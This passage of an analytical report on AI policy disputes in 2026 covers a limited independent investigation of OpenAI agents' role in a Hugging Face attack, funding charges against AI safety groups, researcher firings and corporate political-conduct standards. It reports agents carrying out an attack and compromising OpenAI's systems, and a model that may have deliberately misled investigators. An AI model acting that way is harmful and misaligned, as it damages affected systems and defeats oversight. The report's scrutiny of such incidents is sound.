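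After the Hugging Face incident became public, METR set out what a full investigation should cover, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to only part of that scope.

| Subject | METR's proposal | OpenAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agents did and how they reasoned | Included | Included |
| Whether they would have done something worse | Included | Excluded |
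| How training produced the behaviour | Included | Excluded |
| Whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work | Included | Excluded |
| Time | Possibly weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI also chose the dates under review. Those dates excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Within these limits, the investigators had substantial access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they revised the report heavily as a result. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

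The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. There was also far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

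OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could describe their terms and say whether OpenAI had cut anything important, so readers would at least know where to be careful. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had removed some context about how the main model was trained. Anthropic had proposed a stricter rule in June, which the California committee quoted in its analysis of SB 813. Under that rule, an evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to publish, including concerns about the developer's conduct.

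A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency investigating plane crashes has, required by law if necessary. The investigators were grateful and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views can be right. The public learned much more from voluntary access than it would have from OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI decided which questions it would answer.

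Like a grant that might be renewed, voluntary access also gives METR and Redwood a reason not to embarrass OpenAI, because they will want to be let in again after the next incident. Their donors' interests could bias them in the other direction. Redwood receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The foundation's main donor had personally invested in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The report is open about its own weaknesses, which is some evidence that neither interest distorted it.

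### Does company support weaken the rules?

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the Illinois bill a positive development but a low baseline. He told Schweikert that modest standards like these might lead to stronger ones or "get locked in as the long-term norm". A company that helped pass a law can tell legislators that the problem is solved, and advocates who praised the law will find it awkward to disagree.

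So far the rules have become stronger. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped less than a year earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the stricter bill, SB 315. Daniel Didech, its sponsor in the Illinois House, argued that state laws make Congress more likely to act.

Congress is also where Iwry's worry is most serious. A federal law based on SB 315 would extend its audits nationwide, but if it also stopped states from going further, it would keep in place a standard under which companies mostly write their own safety rules. OpenAI's calls for harmonisation do not specify whether it wants the federal law to be a minimum or a maximum.

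### Conviction, commercial interest or pressure

Conviction explains Anthropic's conduct better than it explains OpenAI's. In March 2024 Anthropic wrote that it expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, though it thought the right standards were still unclear. It endorsed SB 53 when OpenAI would not. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for government power to block the release of unsafe models. This record is fairly consistent, but Anthropic also asked California to weaken SB 1047 in 2024, and it endorsed SB 53 only after the bill no longer required audits.

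Commercial interest best explains OpenAI's support for SB 315. Niedermeyer testified in April, before the Hugging Face incident, and by then California and New York had already regulated the company. Once two large states have similar laws, a third state's law is much cheaper to follow if it copies them. The audit requirement complicates this explanation because, as Kudon complained, it made Illinois different from the other two states. OpenAI may have decided that a yearly audit was worth accepting to get a model for federal law that it could take to Congress.

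Pressure probably explains why OpenAI acted when it did in the summer. It agreed to the investigation about a week after disclosing its agents' role in the attack, and it endorsed the California bills the week Coxon resigned. Whether pressure also prompted "Pacing the Frontier" is less clear. The letter also appeared about a week after the disclosure, but collecting more than a thousand signatures across competing companies probably took longer, so its organisers may have started before they knew about the attack. The employees who signed had less to gain than their employers did, so most of them probably signed out of conviction.

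A company's motives matter more to advocates when an arrangement is voluntary than when a law binds the company. Illinois can fine OpenAI regardless of why it supported SB 315, but OpenAI can refuse to repeat the voluntary METR investigation once attention fades. Anthropic would face a harder test if it had a model ready to sell while legislators were considering a bill to give a regulator the power Amodei described.

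## Autumn 2026: the dispute over who funds the warnings about AI

On the evening of 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward AI that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, which made the warning seem less abstract than it would have a year before. The thread drew more than 123 million views within a day, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to Coxon's message. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted it.

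Coxon was making a prediction and did not reveal any hidden incident. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Four days after his thread, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for slower development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within hours.

Polling by David Shor, collected by TheZvi, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance among the voters Shor polled, but its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year.

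Opponents of regulation therefore had a reason to act before voters began choosing candidates on the issue. Forlini (2026) wrote in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that these opponents used culture-war rhetoric to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

### What Trump's officials and advisers said

On 14 September Donald Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X that week, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

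Emil Michael, who had proposed investigating reporters when he was at Uber, was now the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, complained that "sanctimonious rhetoric" was meant to force the military into submission. He probably meant Anthropic, which had a dispute with the Pentagon unrelated to nonprofits because it had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

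David Sacks had been making a more specific charge for almost a year. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that in November 2025 he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of effective altruists. He repeated the phrase in September 2026. He had left his job as White House AI adviser earlier that year for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), though some accounts still used his old title.

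He kept a good deal of influence. In May he persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through a longer government review, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

In the week of 21 September, a memo on effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. News stories that called it a "White House memo" therefore overstated its official standing.

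Its author wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The author called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

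The memo also covered abortion, veganism and legal protection for "digital minds", without directly tying any of them to Amodei. It mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried too, the effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud. None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous or who pays for AI safety research. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety, which suggests the author chose the material for its effect on conservative readers.

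### The charge about money

Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the financial version of the argument in a long post on X on 14 September. He claimed that Anthropic benefited from frightening stories about AI because they raised the value of its shares. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz owned some of those shares, and his wealth supported METR, the nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. Bass thought this explained what he saw as METR's curiously positive reviews of Anthropic, and he wanted Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check whether its claims were true.

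Amodei had just proposed giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement of that kind with METR the same month. Readers who would rely on METR's judgement therefore had good reason to ask who funded METR.

Others soon widened the accusation. On 17 September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations warning about AI. The Examiner had made a similar argument in May against Humans First, an AI campaign aimed at Trump's supporters. The Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the campaign to a project of the Center for AI Safety and to early money from Open Philanthropy.

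The Stanford Review alleged a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face attack, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* alleged that the effort was meant to create a cartel of the largest AI companies. Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025.

Bass's accusation depends on money having reached METR and influenced its work, while the Stanford Review's depends on people having planned the warnings together. Proof of one would not necessarily support the other.

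### Checking the funding chain

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Good Ventures is the couple's foundation. Coefficient Giving, a legally separate organization, recommends and makes grants with their money.

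| Link | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moskovitz's fortune included Anthropic shares | Funding round in 2021; his own statements | Documented |
| Good Ventures holds the shares | Moskovitz says they are "entirely in our foundation"; the foundation's latest tax filing does not name Anthropic | Probable, not documented |
| Coefficient Giving holds the shares | Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies it | Disputed, probably wrong |
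| Good Ventures supports Coefficient Giving | It is the founding partner | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research | A $36 million grant, reported by Stan | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two awards totalling $3.7 million | Documented |
| Coefficient Giving funds METR | It supported METR's former parent organisation in 2022; Protos cites no grant to METR itself | Disputed |
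| Coefficient Giving funds Encode | Critics name other donors | Unsupported |

The link to METR matters most to Bass, but it is the weakest part of the chain. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and Protos does not identify the donors. A list of them would test his claim better than any estimate of Moskovitz's shares.

METR's personal ties to Anthropic are better documented than its financial ones. A 2024 METR page, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes Karnofsky as an unpaid adviser. He was then at Open Philanthropy and already married to Anthropic's president, and he now works for Anthropic. METR disclosed the marriage on the page, but the conflict of interest was real, and an evaluator that wants outsiders to trust its reports on Anthropic would have been wiser to choose another adviser.

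The Tarbell Center supports journalists who cover AI. It acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its money as of 2025, and says donors do not control its reporting. This heavy dependence on one source doesn't show that Tarbell's journalists exaggerate the danger, but readers of an alarming article by one of them would reasonably want to know where the money came from.

Encode's known funding is linked to Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, not to the investor in Bass's chain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, according to Amuse on X. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz also took part, so an early Anthropic investor does seem to support Encode.

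The Stanford Review incorrectly wrote that Tallinn currently leads the Future of Life Institute, Encode's other named supporter. He helped found the institute, but its president is Max Tegmark.

Anthropic's own donation to a nonprofit in the Public First network gave critics a more direct example of the company's money in politics than a link traced through a donor's share portfolio and two foundations.

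### What a shared donor proves

Sharing a donor may suggest that groups have a common interest, but it does not show that the donor gave instructions or changed anyone's conclusions. The same is true of George Soros's grants to Facebook's critics.

Moskovitz himself gave an incomplete answer: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This addresses the suspicion that he was getting richer, but if the shares rise, the foundation has more to give away, and groups such as Redwood could benefit.

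Stan makes the serious version of this argument. Berger told Semafor that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Groups that scrutinise both companies may therefore depend on the companies' success for future grants, which could make an evaluator reluctant to publish something that would ruin a listing.

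But the same interest explains the warnings poorly. If public fear led to a slowdown, Anthropic would probably be worth less, at least at first. Forlini reported that the administration itself worried a slowdown could sink the stock market. Under Dossier's cartel theory, the warnings could still serve that interest, since rules that shut out rivals could make Anthropic's shares more valuable. That is possible, but Bass would still need evidence that frightening stories had raised the value of the shares, and that METR had judged Anthropic more gently than other companies. METR's best-known investigation of 2026 was of OpenAI, so Bass could start by comparing it with METR's work on Anthropic.

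The evidence of planning around Coxon's resignation is stronger. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, so someone must have briefed the paper in advance. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three people reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. Some of them probably knew it was coming.

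People who want publicity for an announcement often give a newspaper an early interview and tell their friends when to look for it. The Stanford Review's case for a more sinister explanation relies heavily on people's past jobs, their accounts on an effective altruism forum, and whom they had dated or married. The Review also noted that Anthropic was among the top contributors to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two congressmen who introduced AI bills in July. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so that money must have come from employees or a political committee. Amuse on X, which found the reposts suspicious, conceded that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post".

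Coxon's message also counts against the theory that he was helping Anthropic, because he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. TheZvi argued that if companies were using fear as marketing, they would not discourage their staff from talking about it, and worried employees would not need to resign to speak. This is a good point about Coxon, but it is less convincing about Anthropic as a whole, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, endorsed Coxon's warning 83 minutes after the thread and kept his job.

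### How the accused replied

METR does not seem to have answered Bass directly. According to its conflict policy, it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company, and it seeks "broad and independent funders". But AI companies give it free use of their models. Before the dispute, its founder, Beth Barnes, had written that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She said it accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and kept these donations below half of its funding. Half is a high limit for an organisation that judges those employees' work, though few organisations accused of bias have described their conflicts this plainly.

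Berger replied for Coefficient Giving that the Anthropic shares did not literally go to his organisation. One commenter thought this missed the point, because Karnofsky had co-founded Coefficient Giving and was married to Daniela Amodei. The commenter was right that legal separation doesn't remove a conflict of interest. But Bass had made a claim about where the money went, and Berger was entitled to correct it.

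Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was conciliatory. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026), he said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpreted them, and that it could explain itself better. He said it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health had received much more of the movement's money for years. His centre supports the movement but does not direct it, so he could not answer for METR or Encode.

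In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that he at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He cited an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a strong defence of the movement's character, but it does not settle the narrower question of whether an Anthropic investor should pay for the study of Anthropic's models.

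Anthropic had been trying to distance itself from effective altruism well before September. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was "not a theme of the organization." Time magazine nevertheless found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders. These denials also did little for METR, whose problem was its own donors and advisers.

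The movement has critics on the left as well. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that its ideas could help very rich people excuse their pursuit of wealth and power. An Economist editorial, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, warned that the movement's moral calculations led to odd conclusions. But it also observed that opponents of AI "doomerism" found it easier to attack the people than their argument.

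### Did any frontier company join in?

The loudest attacks came from government officials, Sacks, conservative media and independent writers. The *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir and an ally of Trump, compared the movement to Marxism. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were promoting a more cheerful message about AI, which is different from accusing nonprofits of corruption.

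No frontier company is known to have joined the autumn campaign. Joining in September would have been awkward for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, because their leaders had just agreed with Amodei. None of the three is known to have defended the nonprofits either.

OpenAI had raised much the same suspicion a year earlier, though, when Ann O'Leary defended its subpoenas as a way to learn whether the groups' donors held equity in its competitors. Bass asked that question about Moskovitz and found that he, or at least a foundation, did hold such equity. This partly vindicates O'Leary's question but not the subpoenas, since Bass wrote his post without forcing anyone to hand over documents.

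OpenAI's other suspicion was also still being repeated after the Musk lawsuit ended. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an attack on the movement's student groups, described The Midas Project as a watchdog "which OpenAI has accused of being a covert front" for Musk. The Salient did not mention that no public evidence has confirmed the accusation.

### Congress and the data-center letter

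Bass wanted Congress to look into METR's funding. Two Republican committee chairmen made a formal request about a different matter, though it could be mistaken for a response to him.

On 22 September, Jason Smith, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the select committee on China, wrote to the Treasury secretary and the head of the IRS. According to the conservative site RedState, they asked them to investigate tax-exempt groups that they said had links to China and had helped fund opposition to American data centers. They wrote that a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire living in Shanghai, had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous fund.

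The chairmen relied partly on a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that linked the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 local campaigns in 14 states. Three organisations had already received subpoenas in July after refusing to give the committees documents. None was an AI safety group, and people who oppose a data center usually care about electricity prices and land rather than human extinction, so the letter does not support Bass's charge.

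OpenAI contributed evidence to the data-center dispute in June, when it said it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and wrote posts against data centers. It attributed the accounts to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. OpenAI needs data centers and had an obvious interest in discrediting opposition to them, but its accusation was more limited than some that the chairmen's critics object to. It said the operators were exploiting existing local disputes and did not call ordinary opponents foreign agents.

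### The researchers OpenAI fired

Opponents of effective altruism described AI companies' safety staff and the outside evaluators as a single network. In October, OpenAI fired three researchers over their contact with one of the evaluators, which led to a dispute over the company's own dealings with the supposed network.

The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack that summer. OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

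On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

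The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which takes the researchers' side on the point in dispute. Casar was already worried about AI, and TheZvi attributes his concern to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction. But the lawmakers' questions were fair. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

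OpenAI has good reason to keep some information secret, since details of a powerful model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Disappearing messages could indicate a leak or just ordinary caution, and neither side can easily prove its account because the messages are gone. Searching personal phones is harder to defend unless OpenAI already had grounds to suspect a leak.

California law may not help the researchers much even if they had a safety motive. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. It does not cover a conversation with someone at an outside nonprofit.

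In the letter, the lawmakers wrote that raising concerns inside OpenAI had not always worked. They cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar had written to OpenAI about its safety practices earlier in the year, and the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings.

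On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the attack, raised an alarm more than 30 hours in advance. This suggests that the employees who asked for better monitoring had good reason to. It doesn't prove that OpenAI could have stopped the attack in July, because engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for.

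## What standards of responsible political conduct require

A company can obey the law throughout a policy fight and still treat its opponents badly. OpenAI named itself as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition on a state form, but the people receiving the coalition's emails had little idea OpenAI was involved. Several organisations have written standards that go beyond the law. These standards don't bind AI companies, but they make it easier to say exactly what a company did wrong.

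### Rules for election spending, and who follows them

The Center for Political Accountability's *CPA-Zicklin Model Code of Conduct for Corporate Political Spending* (2022) sets out twelve rules for companies that spend money on elections. The center is a Washington nonprofit that works with the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. A company that adopts the code publishes its payments to candidates, parties and political organisations, and what it gives to trade associations and other tax-exempt groups for political spending. Its board requires those groups to report how they used the money, supervises the company's political spending, and considers the harm that spending might do to society.

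Another rule requires the spending to reflect the company's interests and not those of individual officers. The code does not cover officers who spend their own money to serve the company, so it would not cover Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future.

Every year the Center for Political Accountability scores large companies on 24 indicators, using only what they post on their websites. In its *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025), S&P 500 companies averaged 60.4%. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta both scored 97.1%, and each lost points only because no board committee approves its political spending in advance. Tesla, Musk's carmaker, scored zero for the second year running. That is some evidence of his attitude to disclosure, but it is not a score for xAI. The index covers only companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, so it left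 out xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | 2025 index score | Federal lobbying, January–March 2026 | What it publishes beyond required filings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 97.1% | $7.1 million | A detailed policy, contributions, a partial list of groups |
| Google (Alphabet) | 97.1% | $4.1 million | A detailed policy and its contributions |
| Anthropic | Not covered | $1.6 million | Statements on particular bills |
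| OpenAI | Not covered | $1 million | Statements on particular bills and groups |
| xAI | Not covered | $190,000, reported for X | No standing policy known |

The lobbying figures come from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which credits them to Issue One, a political reform group. Fortune (2026), citing the same analysis, reported that 11 technology companies spent $20 million in the quarter and that the industry's lobbying has nearly doubled since 2020. These totals leave out lobbying in state capitals, where the fights over SB 53 and children's chatbots took place.

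Meta's score shows how little the index measures. The index does not cover lobbying or the political committees that companies run with employees' donations. Alphabet and Meta also earned full marks on trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups because they restrict their payments to these groups to purposes other than elections, and a company with that restriction does not have to itemise the payments. If Meta paid the Digital Childhood Alliance to lobby for age checks in app stores, the payment would not have lowered its score.

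In the index's foreword, Harvard law professor John Coates defends its narrow focus on election spending. He argues that companies rarely spend on elections without also using less visible methods, such as astroturfing or lobbying. That makes election spending a useful sign of where to look for those methods, but a company with a perfect score may still be hiding its use of them.

Meta publishes more on its political engagement page than the index requires. The company says its head of global policy oversees all its political activity, and a committee of independent directors oversees its policy on contributions. Meta also names four political organisations through which it supports state candidates, up from two in an earlier version of the page. A voter who sees the name of one of them, the "Forge the Future Project", on an advertisement would have to look it up to learn that Meta is behind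 it.

The page also lists well over 200 associations and other groups that Meta worked with in 2025, without giving amounts. The list does not include the Digital Childhood Alliance, the National PTA, the Family Online Safety Institute or ConnectSafely. Meta calls the list "representative", so a group's absence does not show whether Meta works with it. Meta may disclose some of these relationships elsewhere, but the list is of little use to a legislator who wants to know whether Meta funds the group in front of her.

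OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not known to publish a comparable page. The public has to rely on the filings that federal and state law require and on statements the companies make during disputes, such as OpenAI's June 2026 statement about Leading the Future.

### Pressure from shareholders

Investors have pushed many listed companies to disclose more about their political spending. The center's allies file a standard shareholder proposal for a company to publish this spending and the policies that govern it. In 2025 the proposal went to a vote at 13 companies, won a majority at five and averaged 41.6% support, according to Skadden's *Support for Shareholder Proposals Regarding Political Accountability and Disclosure Remains Strong* (2025).

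Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2026) reported in *2026 Proxy Season* that average support fell to 31.7% across 12 votes the next year. The Securities and Exchange Commission had changed its rules so that companies could exclude proposals on their own authority, and six of the 29 companies that received this proposal excluded it. Ten others agreed to adopt some or all of it. Carroll, Pahlic and Freed work for the center, so they have an interest in describing the season as a success, but the agreements suggest that a proposal can work without winning a vote.

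This pressure has less effect on the frontier companies. Alphabet and Meta already do most of what the proposal asks, and their founders control most of the votes through special shares. Shareholders could file such proposals at OpenAI and Anthropic if the two companies complete their planned stock market listings. A listing would not by itself force them to disclose political spending, because no federal securities rule requires it. A company's prospectus must describe important lawsuits and business risks, which could include the families' claims over ChatGPT, but it would not normally mention a subpoena to a three-person nonprofit or a grant to a critic.

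### Standards that cover more than elections

Four other standards deal with influence more broadly. Simon Hodgson and Daniel Witte of the consultancy Carnstone wrote the first, *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), with support from the Meridian Institute. Its five principles are legitimacy, transparency, consistency, accountability and opportunity, and they closely follow Transparency International's *Responsible Lobbying Guide* (2018). According to The Good Lobby's *Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024), Carnstone's framework grew out of a dialogue in which civil-society groups wanted to hold their corporate partners accountable. The terms of that dialogue are still confidential, even though transparency is one of the framework's principles.

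Hodgson and Witte count attempts to sway public opinion as lobbying when the aim is to affect a public decision. They also treat company-funded think tanks and charities as possible intermediaries, and they want the company to disclose who ultimately benefits from the lobbying. Their approach would cover an influencer campaign or a parents' coalition that the CPA index leaves out. Under the principle of opportunity, a company should not spend so much that it crowds out other interests, even if the law sets no limit.

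The second standard is the *Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute. The institute convened a taskforce of business leaders, which consulted academics and more than 40 stakeholder groups from across the political spectrum. Under the principles, companies that take part in politics must not "pressure or coerce" employees, shareholders or other stakeholders, and must contribute to public debate in good faith and based on evidence. The institute counts philanthropy and funded research as political activity when the company means them to influence politics.

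According to a piece in Bloomberg Law, these principles cover tactics that are deceptive but mostly legal, such as an energy company's support for local campaigns against green power. The same reasoning applies to a technology company that hides behind a parents' group. But the principles apply only to companies that choose to follow them. *Corporate Political Activity Decision-Making Framework* (Morrison, 2023) lists the first supporters as Aspen Skiing, IBM and the North American businesses of Danone, DSM and Pirelli, none of which is a frontier AI company.

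The other two standards come from international bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on lobbying in 2010 and revised it in 2024. The revised text also covers indirect influence, including campaigns aimed at the media or the public. It is not legally binding, and most of it is guidance for governments on what rules to make. The United States belongs to the OECD, but its federal lobbying law still mainly covers direct contact between lobbyists and officials.

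The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to avoid harming people's rights, check for such harm, and help repair it. In 2021 a UN working group added guidance that warns companies against using lawsuits to silence human rights defenders, the UN's term for people who peacefully promote human rights, whatever their job. The principles create no new legal duties, though some countries have written parts of them into law.

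Someone who campaigns for whistleblowers or children's safety plausibly counts as a human rights defender. The case is weaker for a group that objects to the price at which a charity gives up control of a company. OpenAI subpoenaed groups that did both kinds of work, and it seems strange for their protection as human rights defenders to depend on which campaign OpenAI's lawyers had in mind.

### Four tactics that the standards hardly mention

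The CPA code, the Responsible Lobbying Framework and the Erb principles contain no rule on subpoenas. They deal with companies' efforts to persuade officials and their spending on elections, and a demand for a critic's documents is neither. The Erb rule against pressuring stakeholders comes closest, but OpenAI could argue that it was defending itself against Musk, not taking part in politics. The UN guidance is more useful, although it mainly covers lawsuits against critics rather than demands for evidence from them.

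Opposition research is also largely unregulated. Uber's investigator lied to his sources, which would violate any of the broader standards, but Facebook's consultants say they used public information about George Soros. The Erb principles define good faith as conduct "free from malice", so a company following them would have to consider why it wanted the research, though outsiders would find this hard to enforce.

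The rules on truthfulness have a similar weakness when companies attack a critic's motives. Hodgson and Witte want organisations to be "open, complete and truthful". Completeness matters most here because someone who says only that a critic's donor owns shares in a competitor may be accurate and still leave the audience with a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

The standards don't fully cover grants to likely opponents. The CPA code covers a grant only if the recipient spends it on politics. Hodgson and Witte treat a funded charity as an intermediary, which fits a group that speaks for its donor but not PICO California, which took OpenAI's money and stayed in a coalition that criticises the company. Lobbying disclosures also wouldn't show that a grant had made a group go quiet.

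### Five tests

The useful parts of these standards, together with the federal discovery rules, suggest five questions to ask about a company's conduct.

Disclosure requires that the people a company is trying to persuade can tell who is paying. A form in a state database is not enough if those people see only an email. The Responsible Lobbying Framework supports this reading, because it calls for both an annual report and prompt disclosure to the officials being lobbied.

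Truthfulness covers what a company implies as well as what it says. A company is not being truthful if it arranges accurate statements to suggest something it can't support.

A burden is proportionate if the company could not have met its legitimate need by asking less of the critic. This test applies to the legal costs that OpenAI imposes on Encode. The framework's separate rule on crowding out applies to how much a company spends on its own advocacy, such as OpenAI's spending on advertisements.

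A company's action is retaliatory if the company would have acted differently had its target kept quiet. The evidence is usually in private records, so when the timing and breadth of the action look suspicious, it is fair to expect the company to explain itself and to hold a poor explanation against it.

Consistency means that a company's private lobbying matches its public position, and that it follows the rules it wants others to follow.

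| Episode | Disclosure | Truthfulness | Proportionate burden | No retaliation | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits | Met | Doubtful | Not met | Unproven | Not met |
| The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Not met | Not met | No burden | No sign of it | Not met |
| Meta's reported funding of the Digital Childhood Alliance | Not met, if the reports are right | Doubtful | No burden | No sign of it | Mostly met |
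| Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 | Met | Met | No burden | No sign of it | Mostly met |
| OpenAI's access for METR and Redwood | Mostly met | Met, as far as is known | No burden | Later firings raise doubts | Partly met |

OpenAI meets the disclosure standard for the subpoenas because it acted under its own name and Jason Kwon published the requests. It fails the burden standard mainly because it demanded every donor's name and every document about SB 53. Its motive remains unproven, but Kwon never explained why OpenAI sought those documents through a subpoena that was not about the bill. OpenAI fails the consistency standard because it said it did not oppose SB 53 after privately seeking a broad exemption from it.

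The coalition fails the standards of disclosure and truthfulness because its emails played down OpenAI's role. OpenAI also fails the standard of consistency because it defended its subpoenas as seeking transparency about other groups' funding.

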